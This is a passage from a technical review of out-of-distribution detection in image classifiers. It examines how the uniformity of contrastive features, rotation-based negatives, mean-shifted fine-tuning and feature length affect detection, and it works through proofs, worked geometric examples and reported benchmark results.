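Better measurements of the familiar data cannot determine whether an unfamiliar input will stand out. *MahaVar* suggests statistics for checking how well a network's familiar features meet the assumptions of the paper's theory, but acknowledges that these give no information about the unfamiliar inputs, which are "arbitrary and unknown in advance".

### When familiar features are exactly uniform

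If familiar features fill the sphere evenly, every unfamiliar feature has a familiar one near it, as Sohn and colleagues informally point out. This is why their one-class method tries to reduce uniformity. A short proof gives the stronger result that, in this case, any score built on the distances to the stored training features has an AUROC of 50%, wherever the unfamiliar inputs land.

The proof assumes that the stored features $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are independent draws from the exact uniform distribution, that the test features do not depend on which training inputs the detector stored, and that the detector discards the length of each feature.

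Any rotation R of the sphere preserves distances, so $\|Rx-Rz_i\|=\|x-z_i\|$. It also preserves the uniform distribution, so the rotated set $Rz_1,\dots,Rz_N$ has the same distribution as the original. The distances from $Rx$ to the stored features therefore have the same distribution as the distances from $x$. Any point can be rotated to any other, so every fixed test point has the same distribution of distances, and hence of scores.

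AUROC compares a familiar feature u and an unfamiliar feature v against the same stored set, so their two scores are not independent and the argument needs one more step. The reflection

$$H=I-2ww^\top,\qquad w=\frac{u-v}{\|u-v\|},$$

swaps u and v. If the stored features are reflected too, all distances stay the same, so u and v exchange scores. The reflected set is as likely as the original, so u outscores v exactly as often as v outscores u. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 50%.

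This figure is an average over possible training sets. With any one set, a tight group of unfamiliar features may fall in a slightly sparse patch and score low, but it is just as likely to fall in a slightly crowded one.

The proof holds even when unfamiliar features are far from familiar ones, as they are in high-dimensional spaces. Among 50,000 uniformly random features in 128 dimensions, the one nearest to a given point typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it, an angle of about 69 degrees. Detection still fails because new familiar inputs are just as far from their nearest neighbours.

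Real networks depart from all of these assumptions. Wang and Isola note that a perfectly uniform encoder may not exist if the inputs vary along fewer dimensions than the sphere has. The encoder was also trained on the images whose features the detector stores, so the features of new familiar images may be distributed differently from the stored ones. Feature length may also help detection, since familiar inputs tend to have longer backbone features. The proof doesn't cover scores that use class labels, because these can penalise points near the border between two classes even when the overall density is flat. Such scores still don't help if the unfamiliar features are uniform too, since P and Q are then the same distribution.

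A network can have a uniformity loss close to its minimum and still be far from this limiting case. Suppose a thousand classes each collapse to a single point, with the points equally far apart in 1,024 dimensions. The uniformity loss is −3.95, only 0.04 above the minimum of −3.99. Yet nearly all of the sphere is empty, and a distance score would flag almost any input mapped to a random direction.

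### Six classes on an ordinary sphere

The effect of where an unfamiliar input lands is easiest to see in three dimensions. Suppose six classes are centred on the vertices of an octahedron, at the north pole, the south pole and four equally spaced points on the equator, and each class evenly fills a circular cap around its centre. Neighbouring centres are 90 degrees apart, and a cap of angular radius θ covers a share $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of the sphere.

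With a radius of 20 degrees, each cap covers 3.0% of the sphere and the six together cover 18%. At 45 degrees the caps touch, and each covers 14.6%. Together they cover 88%, leaving eight small gaps, one in the middle of each face of the octahedron.

The detector here scores an input by its closeness to the nearest class centre. If unfamiliar features land in random directions, 18% of them fall inside the narrow caps. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs then also accepts 17% of unfamiliar ones with the narrow caps and 83% with the wide caps. The table gives the AUROC for this case and for three other places the features could land, calculated from the same geometry.

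| Where unfamiliar features land | AUROC, caps of 20° | AUROC, caps of 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 91% | 56% |
| The centres of the eight gaps | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly over one class's cap | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly on a class centre | 0% | 0% |

Widening the caps lowers detection performance by 35 points if the unfamiliar features fall at random and has no effect in the other cases. With the same familiar features, detection can be perfect or worse than guessing, depending on where the unfamiliar features fall.

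### The same picture in 128 dimensions

In the 128 dimensions of a typical projection head, the share of the sphere that the classes cover is a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar input stands out. The cosine between a random direction and any class centre averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. With ten equally spaced centres, the nearest one typically has a cosine of about 0.14, so it is about 82 degrees away.

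Ten equally spaced class centres are 96 degrees apart, so caps around them touch at a radius of 48 degrees. In 128 dimensions, these touching caps cover about $3\times10^{-17}$ of the sphere. Even very loose classes therefore leave almost all of the sphere empty. If unfamiliar features landed in random directions, any reasonable distance score would flag practically all of them.

However, only the dimensions that the unfamiliar features use matter. Ten equally spaced centres lie in a nine-dimensional subspace. If unfamiliar features stay in that subspace, touching caps cover about 18% of the directions in it, and a random direction is about 56 degrees from its nearest centre instead of 82. The three-dimensional picture is then a reasonable guide again.

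### Random directions

Detector results do not fit the idea that the features of unfamiliar inputs point in random directions. With Sun and colleagues' SupCon network, more than a third of CIFAR-100 images passed as familiar, but almost none would have if the directions had been random. Images of house numbers fit the idea better, since few of them passed.

Part of the mismatch comes from the backbone. A ResNet produces its features by setting negative values to zero and then averaging, so every number in a feature vector is zero or positive, and no two feature vectors can have a negative cosine similarity. If the numbers were absolute values of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, even two random vectors would be fairly similar, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.64.

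*GEODE* (2026) measures the share of an unfamiliar feature's squared length that lies in the subspace the final classifier uses. With ten classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, a random direction would have about 2% of its squared length there. PFS, a training method that pushes unfamiliar features out of that subspace, still leaves 7.3%.

PFS also shows that moving unfamiliar features away from the classes does not always help. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its nearest-neighbour AUROC on near inputs is 14.38%, far worse than guessing, while a version of *GEODE*'s method reaches 91.11%. *GEODE* attributes the PFS result to the distances between familiar and unfamiliar features becoming nearly constant. If they were exactly constant, AUROC would equal the share of familiar inputs whose own neighbours are closer than that distance, so most familiar inputs must have been further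 from their neighbours than unfamiliar inputs were from theirs.

### Orthogonality to the familiar classes

A more specific claim comes from Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*. They start from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers, when the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means spread out at equal angles. They propose that unfamiliar features meanwhile become orthogonal (perpendicular) to the familiar classes. To test this they track the average absolute cosine

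$$\mathrm{Avg}_c\left|\frac{\mu_c^\top\mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}\|}\right|,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean feature of class c and $\mu^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the mean feature of the whole unfamiliar dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as unfamiliar data. The value fell during training in both networks and ended much lower in the transformer.

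This is limited evidence, because the test uses only the mean of the unfamiliar features. Suppose the six octahedron classes sit in a four-dimensional space. Half of the unfamiliar features lie midway between the north pole and the fourth axis, and the other half lie midway between the south pole and the fourth axis. Their mean points along the fourth axis, perpendicular to all six classes, yet each feature has a cosine of 0.71 with a class centre. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a result about the mean does not carry over to every input. To support the stronger reading, they plot transformer features on the two main directions of variation in the familiar data. The familiar classes form separate clusters and the unfamiliar inputs gather around the origin, but the plot leaves out the other 766 directions.

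Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so a measured cosine near zero cannot show whether training drives unfamiliar features away from the classes or leaves them unrelated.

The detector built on the claim measures the share of a feature's length that lies in the main directions of the familiar data:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}.$$

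Here h(x) is the feature and P projects it onto the first d principal components, the directions in which the familiar features vary most. A feature with length 3 inside this subspace and 4 outside it has length 5 and scores 3/5 = 0.6. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the unfamiliar mean scores zero if collapse and orthogonality hold perfectly. Their proof uses a lemma that projection keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both become 1 when projected onto the first axis. The conclusion still holds without the lemma, because a vector perpendicular to every class mean is also perpendicular to every direction the means span.

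Results vary by network and dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 95.92% on house numbers and 86.61% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the geometric score alone averaged 91.51% with one transformer, 71.85% with a ResNet-50 and 60.10% with DeiT, a transformer trained partly to match another network's outputs. Multiplying the score by the classifier's largest output raised these averages to 94.05%, 78.89% and 77.44%. ImageNet's thousand class means can span all 768 dimensions of a transformer's features, leaving no direction perpendicular to all of them. The ResNet-50's features have 2,048 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain its weak result. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose d for each unfamiliar dataset using its test results, which favours their method, although they report that performance changes little once d is large enough.

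### Between the classes

If unfamiliar inputs share some features with several classes, they should land in the gaps between clusters. Ming and colleagues use a training loss that suits this assumption, with one term that pulls each class towards its centre and another that pushes the centres apart. A point midway between two of ten equally spaced centres is 48 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.67. Such a point is much harder to flag than a random direction, and a detector's success depends on how tightly each class clusters around its centre.

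*MahaVar* measures the Mahalanobis distance from each test image to every class mean in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Familiar images have one short distance and many long ones. Unfamiliar images tend to have long distances to every class, without a clear minimum. *MahaVar* therefore adds the variance of these distances to the usual nearest-class score.

A theorem in the same paper states when this works. After subtracting the overall mean and rescaling to length 1, let R be the length of every class mean and ε the largest distance of a familiar feature from its own mean. With C equally spaced classes, familiar inputs always have the higher variance (for ordinary squared distances) if the unfamiliar feature satisfies

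$$\max_c\left|\hat\phi(x^{\mathrm{out}})^\top\mu_c\right|<\frac{R(R-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}}.$$

This condition assumes that an unfamiliar input lands where its similarity to every class is below a limit. For ten classes with R = 0.95 and ε = 0.35, the limit is 0.19, and random directions in 512 dimensions almost always stay below it. A point midway between two classes exceeds it, because its inner product with each of their means is 0.63. For a thousand classes the limit drops to 0.018, and even a random direction in 1,024 dimensions exceeds it for many classes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the score may still work when the condition fails.

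The paper also tests a weaker prediction, that features of familiar inputs have a larger share of their squared length in the subspace of the class means than features of unfamiliar inputs do. On average, this held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. This suggests that features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie partly outside that subspace, but the averages don't rule out many individual exceptions that lie inside it.

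On ImageNet, adding the variance raised average AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, adding the variance lowered AUROC on images of house numbers from 90.24% to 85.18% and raised FPR95 from 60.15% to 83.94%. One likely reason is that many images of house numbers, like familiar images, lie much closer to one class than to the others.

### On top of a familiar class

An encoder can only separate inputs by the features it has learned. A network that recognises dogs by fur, ears and muzzle may give a photograph of a wolf nearly the same feature vector as a dog, because the wolf has all three. If two inputs have the same feature vector, every score computed from it is the same for both, so no choice of distance or threshold can separate them.

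*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from another distribution. Where the learned features do not distinguish the two groups, no detector using them can avoid the resulting errors. Even where they do, only a few feature dimensions may be useful, and nobody can identify them without examples of the unfamiliar data. A detector that weights all dimensions by how familiar inputs vary may therefore obscure the useful ones.

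The ResNet-18 results of Ben Ammar and colleagues fit this account. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, their method reached an AUROC of 70.26%, below the 75.35% of the classifier's plain confidence. CIFAR-100 has no class for cats, dogs or horses, but it does have lions, wolves and cattle, so the images overlap in appearance without sharing labels, as near unfamiliar inputs do. Ben Ammar and colleagues mistakenly attribute the difficulty to CIFAR-100 including all the labels of CIFAR-10.

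In the two-dimensional plots of features in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), many unfamiliar images lie apart from the familiar clusters and others lie close to particular classes. Reducing features to two dimensions distorts distances, so these plots can suggest that both cases occur but cannot show how often.

Detector rankings give indirect evidence that different kinds of unfamiliar input land in different parts of the feature space. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the familiar data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. On convolutional networks such as ResNets, scores based on how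 clearly one class beats the others did best on near data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the data moved further away. This would be expected if near inputs land on or beside the classes and far ones land in emptier regions. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mainly those measuring how much of a feature lies outside the familiar subspace, which agrees with the orthogonality that Ben Ammar and colleagues saw in their vision transformers.

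The same study also suggests that the gap in the argument should not be given too much importance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to predict which detectors would be competitive from eight measurements of neural collapse on a network's familiar data. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Compared with using the strongest single detector everywhere, its shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55 to 80%. The model needed no unfamiliar data for the new network, but it had learned from detection results on the usual kinds of benchmark datasets. Familiar features can therefore help to choose a detector when future unfamiliar inputs resemble past ones, which is an assumption about Q.

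## How too much uniformity hides unfamiliar inputs

If familiar features covered the sphere perfectly evenly, no score based on distances could beat guessing, as proved in the last section. Trained networks don't reach perfect uniformity, and we can only find out through experiments how much partial uniformity worsens detection. Most of these experiments use one-class training, where the familiar data is a single group, such as dogs.

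### Two objections to contrastive training on one class

Sohn and colleagues object to the contrastive loss in this setting on two grounds. One is class collision, the pushing apart of images that all belong to the familiar class. Deep SVDD, an earlier one-class method, trains in the opposite direction. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\phi(x)-c\|^2\right],$$

the average squared distance between the features φ(x) of familiar images and a fixed centre c, so the familiar features end up close together.

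The other ground is the state that training approaches, a filled sphere where every unfamiliar feature has a familiar one beside it.

Class collision does not always lead to this state. A network can push the features of different dogs apart within a small region of the sphere and leave the rest empty, and a distance score will still flag anything that lands outside that region. The pushing probably harms detection most once it has spread familiar features into the places where unfamiliar ones land.

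One way to avoid the problem is to remove the negatives, as *Deep Contrastive One-Class Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does for sensor readings over time. Its loss pulls both members of each positive pair towards a common centre. A separate term penalises the network when the variance within a batch drops below a threshold, because otherwise all features could shrink to a single point. This term has a smaller weight than the pull, since too much spread would work against the pull.

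### Batch size and distance from the uniform distribution

Theorem 1 describes training with many negatives, so smaller batches should leave the features less uniform. To vary uniformity, Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on single classes of CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, five times each. In their version of the loss, a batch of 32 gives each positive pair 31 negatives, and a batch of 512 gives 511.

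They measured uniformity with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Here the distributions are the network's features and random points spread uniformly over the sphere. The calculation uses a kernel k, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)],$$

where z and z′ are independent familiar features, and u and u′ are independent uniform points. If the features are uniform too, the terms cancel and MMD is zero. A higher MMD therefore means less uniform features.

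With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is closely related to the uniformity loss. The average of k(z, u) over uniform points u is the same for every feature z, so the last two terms combine into a constant:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}}-e^{\mathcal{L}_{\min}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ is the lowest possible uniformity loss, −3.94 in 128 dimensions at t = 2. Uniformity losses of −3.60 and −3.86 then correspond to MMDs of about 0.088 and 0.040. Sohn and colleagues plot the logarithm of MMD, which falls without limit as the features approach uniformity. It therefore separates nearly uniform networks whose uniformity losses would look almost the same.

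At the output of the projection head, larger batches gave lower MMD, so the features were more uniform. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar features using a weighted sum of kernel values, much like a kernel density score. Its AUROC was only slightly above 50% when the features were nearly uniform. Detection was best at a batch size of 32. With fewer than 16 images per batch it got worse again, although the features were even less uniform. Sohn and colleagues think that such small batches keep the network from learning useful features.

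Less uniform features (higher MMD) also went with better detection across 50 results, which came from two training methods (the plain loss and one with rotated copies, described below), five batch sizes from 32 to 512 and five random seeds. The correlation between log MMD and AUROC was 0.914 when the detector used the head's output and 0.774 when it used backbone features.

These correlations probably overstate how well uniformity predicts detection. They leave out batch sizes 8 and 16, where the relationship does not hold. They also pool two training methods that differ in more than uniformity, and those other differences may account for part of the correlation. All 50 results come from one-class CIFAR-10, so they may not apply to pretrained classifiers, which a later section discusses.

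### Head features and backbone features

Detection was close to chance only when it used the head's output, and most detectors use backbone features instead. In Sohn and colleagues' main comparison, backbone features of networks trained with the plain contrastive loss reached an average AUROC of 89.0% on one-class CIFAR-10. The MMD in both correlations was computed from the head's output, so the correlation of 0.774 relates uniformity in the head to detection in the backbone.

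Much of the spreading may happen in the head. When Sohn and colleagues added layers to the head, detection improved on backbone features and worsened on the head's output. They attribute this to the head fitting the contrastive task too closely. If that is right, uniformity measured on the head's output will overstate the harm to detection that uses backbone features.

The backbone can also become too uniform if training goes on long enough. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (2023), Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results over four classes. Detection peaked within a few hundred epochs and then deteriorated significantly. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the same features, a common measure of feature quality, peaked at about the same time but fell only slightly afterwards.

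To see what had changed, they fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution to the normalised backbone features. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top z}$, where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the features cluster around it. At κ = 0 the distribution is uniform. In SimCLR, κ started fairly high and fell steadily throughout training, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also showed the features becoming more uniform.

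Yousef and colleagues repeated the training with SimSiam, a method that uses positive pairs but no negatives. Its features also became more uniform, but much more slowly, and detection performance stayed nearly constant after peaking.

This is better evidence than the batch-size test because feature quality held steady while uniformity and detection changed together. But it doesn't rule out overfitting. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images, and after thousands of epochs a network may place new dog images farther from the stored ones than it did early on, which would lower AUROC even if the overall spread stayed the same.

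The proposed remedy is to divide the backbone features by their length before they enter the head. Feature length then no longer affects the loss, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the features' directions. With this step, SimCLR's features stayed more concentrated and detection remained effective for thousands of epochs. After 5,000 epochs, detection was much better than without the step, and the linear classifier was about as accurate.

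In their main comparison, the step raised SimCLR's AUROC from 86.3% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5% to 84.0% on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100. The gain was larger when unfamiliar images made up 10% of the training set, with AUROC on CIFAR-10 rising from 65.6% to 79.8%. There are exceptions, although Yousef and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the step lowered SimSiam's AUROC from 95.9% to 95.0% when the training data was clean.

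Batch size can also affect detection in SimSiam, which uses no negatives. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 78.0% with batches of 32 and 89.6% with batches of 512. With two normalisation steps, one after the backbone and one after the head, the figures were 92.9% and 91.7%. The instability at small batches came largely from gradient flow through SimSiam's network, so a poor result at a small batch size may be unrelated to uniformity.

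### Rotated copies as separate images

Small batches limit what a network can learn, so Sohn and colleagues looked for a way to keep the familiar images compact without small batches. Their method, distribution augmentation, quadruples the training set by adding copies of every image turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The loss treats each turned copy as a separate image. Two crops of an upright dog still form a positive pair, but the upright dog and the same dog turned by 90 degrees are negatives for each other.

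The loss now spreads four groups of images over the sphere, one for each orientation. If the network can tell the orientations apart, the upright images may occupy only part of the sphere, with a clearer boundary around them. Sohn and colleagues measured a higher MMD at the head's output and much better detection with rotated copies.

The table gives the average AUROC on backbone features for two detectors. The kernel SVM rates an input mostly by how many familiar features lie nearby, while the linear SVM compares it with a single direction.

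| Familiar data | Kernel SVM, plain loss | Kernel SVM, rotated copies | Linear SVM, plain loss | Linear SVM, rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89.0% | 92.5% | 85.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | 82.4% | 86.5% | 74.9% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 93.9% | 94.8% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Cats and dogs (2 classes) | 87.7% | 89.6% | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| Faces without glasses | 83.5% | 84.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
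| Mean, weighted by number of classes | 86.9% | 89.9% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

The average score rose from 86.9% to 89.9%, but CIFAR-100 makes up nearly half of that average. Weighting the five datasets equally would reduce the gain from 3.0 points to 2.3. On faces, where the unfamiliar images show people wearing glasses, the kernel SVM gained one point, less than the variation between runs. The linear SVM did best there with the plain loss, and its score fell by more than three points with rotated copies. Glasses may shift a face's features in a consistent direction, which a linear score can pick up even when the surrounding space is crowded.

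Sohn and colleagues also tested whether a single Gaussian could describe the features of networks trained with rotated copies. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian reached an AUROC of 92.0%, close to the 92.4% reached by kernel density estimation, which fits the idea that the familiar features form one compact group. On photographs of manufactured goods with defects, distribution augmentation raised AUROC from 80.2% to 86.5%.

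### Why rotation helps

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, developed nearly the same method at the same time but explained it differently. They treat rotated images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, so that training includes separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Their full method also trains a small classifier to predict the rotation and uses its output in the detection score. On one-class CIFAR-10, the plain loss reached 87.9%, rotated negatives alone 91.6% and the full method 94.3%.

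They also compared using a transformation to create positive pairs, as cropping does, with using it to create negatives. The figures are average AUROCs on one-class CIFAR-10, where the plain loss scored 87.9%. The last column gives the AUROC for telling transformed images from originals with a plainly trained network, which measures how unfamiliar the transformation makes an image look.

| Transformation | Used for positive pairs | Used for negatives | How detectable it is |
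|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 73.1% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Blanking out a patch | 84.3% | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Blurring | 88.0% | 89.2% | 76.0% |
| Adding noise | 85.5% | 89.3% | 74.4% |
| Edge filter | 85.0% | 88.3% | 69.2% |

Rotation and shuffling are the easiest to detect and also the most useful as negatives, as Tack and colleagues' explanation predicts. The other four follow this pattern less closely. The method made almost no difference to ordinary classification on unlabelled CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier scored 90.48% with the plain loss and 90.19% with the full method. As in the long training runs of Yousef and colleagues, detection changed while the usual measure of feature quality stayed about the same.

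Sohn and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that rotated copies help by resembling unfamiliar images. Adding mirror images as separate instances raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 90.7%, although a mirrored dog looks as familiar as the original. They also randomly rotated the training images, which made rotated images part of the familiar data. The AUROC of a network trained only to predict the rotation then fell to 60.7%, while distribution augmentation still reached 92.4%.

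The second test also fits poorly with the proposed explanation. If the familiar images already come in all orientations, the rotated copies don't form separate groups that could confine the familiar images to part of the sphere. The gain may come partly from other sources, such as a larger effective training set or features that record orientation in more detail.

Rotation doesn't help with every kind of image. Tack and colleagues used photographs of surface textures as familiar data and textiles as unfamiliar data. Rotation made detection worse than with the plain loss, while adding noise improved it. A rotated texture looks much like the original, so the loss pushes apart images of the same kind, and the rotation classifier has little to learn from.

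In *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024) therefore choose the transformations separately for each dataset. They compare the features of original and transformed images in a pretrained network, then give transformations that change the distribution more a higher probability of being used. They report an average AUROC gain of 7% across varied datasets, with half the variance.

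Artificial negatives can also be too different from the familiar data. Mirzaei and colleagues show this with a model in which familiar inputs, real outliers and artificial negatives follow Gaussians of equal width. Suppose the real outliers lie two standard deviations from the familiar inputs. If the artificial negatives lie in the same place as the real outliers, the best threshold is halfway between them and the familiar inputs, and the detector misjudges 16% of each group. If the negatives lie four standard deviations away in the same direction, the threshold moves out to two standard deviations, and half of the real outliers pass as familiar. The transformation that changes the images most is therefore not always the best choice.

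### Moving the origin

Many detectors start from a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it on the familiar images. Reiss and Hoshen (2021) found in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* that fine-tuning with the contrastive loss made detection worse within a few epochs, though they had expected it to work well.

They explain that a pretrained network already places the images of one class in a small region of the sphere. The contrastive loss falls fastest if the network spreads these images out, so training mostly does that and does little for alignment. On the airplane class of CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between different images fell towards zero, but the similarity between an image and its altered copy did not rise. The large changes also destroyed useful properties of the pretrained features. Detection collapsed at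 every temperature they tried, including lower ones.

Their mean-shifted loss measures angles from the centre of the familiar features instead of the origin. It first computes

$$c=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\phi_0(x)}{\|\phi_0(x)\|}\right],$$

the average normalised feature of the training images in the pretrained network $\phi_0$. During fine-tuning, it divides each new feature by its length, subtracts c and applies the usual contrastive loss to the cosine similarities of the results.

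In two dimensions, for example, two familiar features 20 degrees on either side of (1, 0) lie at about (0.94, 0.34) and (0.94, −0.34). Their cosine similarity is 0.77, so the ordinary loss would push them a long way apart. If they are the only training features, c is (0.94, 0). Subtracting c leaves (0, 0.34) and (0, −0.34), which have a cosine similarity of −1, so measured from c the two features are already as far apart in angle as they can be.

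The mean-shifted loss still encourages uniformity, but in the features' directions from the centre c. Features can satisfy it while staying in a small region of the original sphere. These directions are already well spread when training starts, so training can mainly bring positive pairs together. On the bird class, familiar and unfamiliar images had overlapping angles to the centre after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, but not after mean-shifted fine-tuning.

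With a pretrained ResNet-152, Reiss and Hoshen's nearest-neighbour score reached 97.2% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2% for PANDA, an earlier method that pulls features towards a centre. The same network reached 95.8% without fine-tuning when its features were divided by their length, so the new loss added 1.4 points. When nine CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and the tenth was not, the loss added 4.9 points, raising the result from 80.4% to 85.3%. PANDA, whose single centre suits a mixture of classes poorly, reached 78.5% on that task.

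The method depends on good starting features. Reiss and Hoshen found that it did not improve on ordinary contrastive losses when they trained a network from scratch, because the centre of random features carries no information about the class. Yousef and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation with a pretrained ResNet-50 on house numbers, treating one digit as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. The adapted network reached 68%, against 93.8% for a SimCLR network trained from scratch with their normalisation step. The mean-shifted loss also eventually degrades the features, though more slowly than PANDA, so Reiss and Hoshen stop training early.

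### Feature length

Uniformity describes only the directions of features. Their lengths before normalisation can also help to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

The score that Tack and colleagues use with a plain contrastive network multiplies the two:

$$s(x)=\max_m\,\mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\|z(x)\|.$$

Here z(x) is the head's output before normalisation, $x_m$ runs over the training images and sim is cosine similarity. With this score, Tack and colleagues' plain SimCLR networks, trained with a batch size of 512, reached 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10. Sohn and colleagues' head features were only slightly better than guessing at that batch size. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the training settings differ and Tack and colleagues also average the score over altered copies of each test image. But they suggest that the lengths of head features may still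 carry information when their directions are nearly useless.

They separated the two parts for networks trained with the full CSI method:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | ImageNet-30 (30 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest training image | 90.12% | 86.57% | 83.18% |
| Length only | 92.70% | 87.71% | 88.56% |
| Similarity times length | 93.32% | 88.79% | 89.32% |

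Length alone beat similarity alone on all three datasets. On ImageNet-30, adding similarity to length gained less than a point.

Tack and colleagues suspect that training makes familiar features longer, even though the loss ignores length, because added length is an easy way to bring the directions of two altered copies together. Two vectors a distance of 1 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.875 if both have length 2, and 0.995 if both have length 10. The network can therefore improve alignment by making features longer without moving the copies any closer.

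Le-Gia and Ahn (2023), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put this on firmer ground. They assume that the features of one image's altered copies follow a Gaussian whose mean has length μ, and they prove that the expected cosine similarity of two copies rises with μ when the scatter stays the same. If σ is the scatter along the mean direction, the expected similarity can't exceed

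$$\left(\Phi(\mu/\sigma)-\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\right)^2,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The limit is 0.47 when μ equals σ and 0.91 when μ is twice σ. Good alignment therefore requires a mean that is long relative to the scatter. Training applies this pressure only to familiar images.

Le-Gia and Ahn also followed feature lengths during training. For both familiar and unfamiliar images, lengths rose quickly for a few epochs and then shrank gradually, but the features of familiar images ended up longer. This difference between the groups helps detection, even though the loss does not keep lengthening familiar features.

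Feature length seems to help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images only when the network has trained on the familiar ones. Reiss and Hoshen found that the feature lengths of familiar and unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images overlapped in a network pretrained on ImageNet. The network had not trained on either group, so there wasn't any particular reason for one to have longer features. Discarding length raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 92.5% to 95.8%.

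Sun and colleagues' better results with normalised features are consistent with length being useful, because they compared them with distances between raw features, which mix length with direction. Tack and colleagues compare directions first and then multiply by the length, so a long feature from a familiar input scores as more familiar without appearing far from its neighbours.

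## Spread between classes and spread within them

In one-class training, a uniform spread mostly harmed detection because it scattered inputs that belonged together. With labelled classes, features can spread within classes, as members scatter around their class centre, or between classes, as the centres move apart. The uniformity loss rewards both, since it averages over pairs of features without regard to class. Within-class spread usually harms a distance-based detector, while between-class spread usually helps it, provided that unfamiliar inputs land between the classes.

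### How the variance divides

Let z be a unit-length feature, $m_c$ the mean feature of class c, $p_c$ the share of inputs in that class and m the mean of all features. A class mean lies inside the sphere, because the average of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1. The variance of any set of vectors is their average squared length minus the squared length of their average. Every z has length 1, so the variance within class c is $1-\|m_c\|^2$, and averaging over classes gives

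$$W=1-\sum_c p_c\|m_c\|^2 .$$

The same rule, applied to the class means, gives the variance between classes:

$$B=\sum_c p_c\|m_c\|^2-\|m\|^2 .$$

Adding the two cancels the sum and leaves

$$W+B=1-\|m\|^2 .$$

If the overall mean is zero, the within-class variance W and the between-class variance B add up to 1, so tightening the classes pushes their means apart. In the octahedron example, where six classes fill caps around the vertices, W is 0.27 and B is 0.73 with caps of 45 degrees. With caps of 20 degrees, W falls to 0.06 and B rises to 0.94.

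However, the angle between neighbouring class centres (class means scaled to length 1) is 90 degrees in both cases, because tightening only moves each class mean outward along its own direction. The identity therefore guarantees a greater distance between class means but guarantees nothing about the angles between class centres. Most methods in this section use those angles.

W can also be written in terms of tolerance, the mean similarity of features that share a class. For classes of equal size, tolerance equals the average of $\|m_c\|^2$, so W is 1 minus the tolerance. Wang and Liu's most accurate ordinary contrastive network on CIFAR-10 had a tolerance of 0.18, so about 82% of its variance was within classes and at most 18% between them, as one would expect from training without labels.

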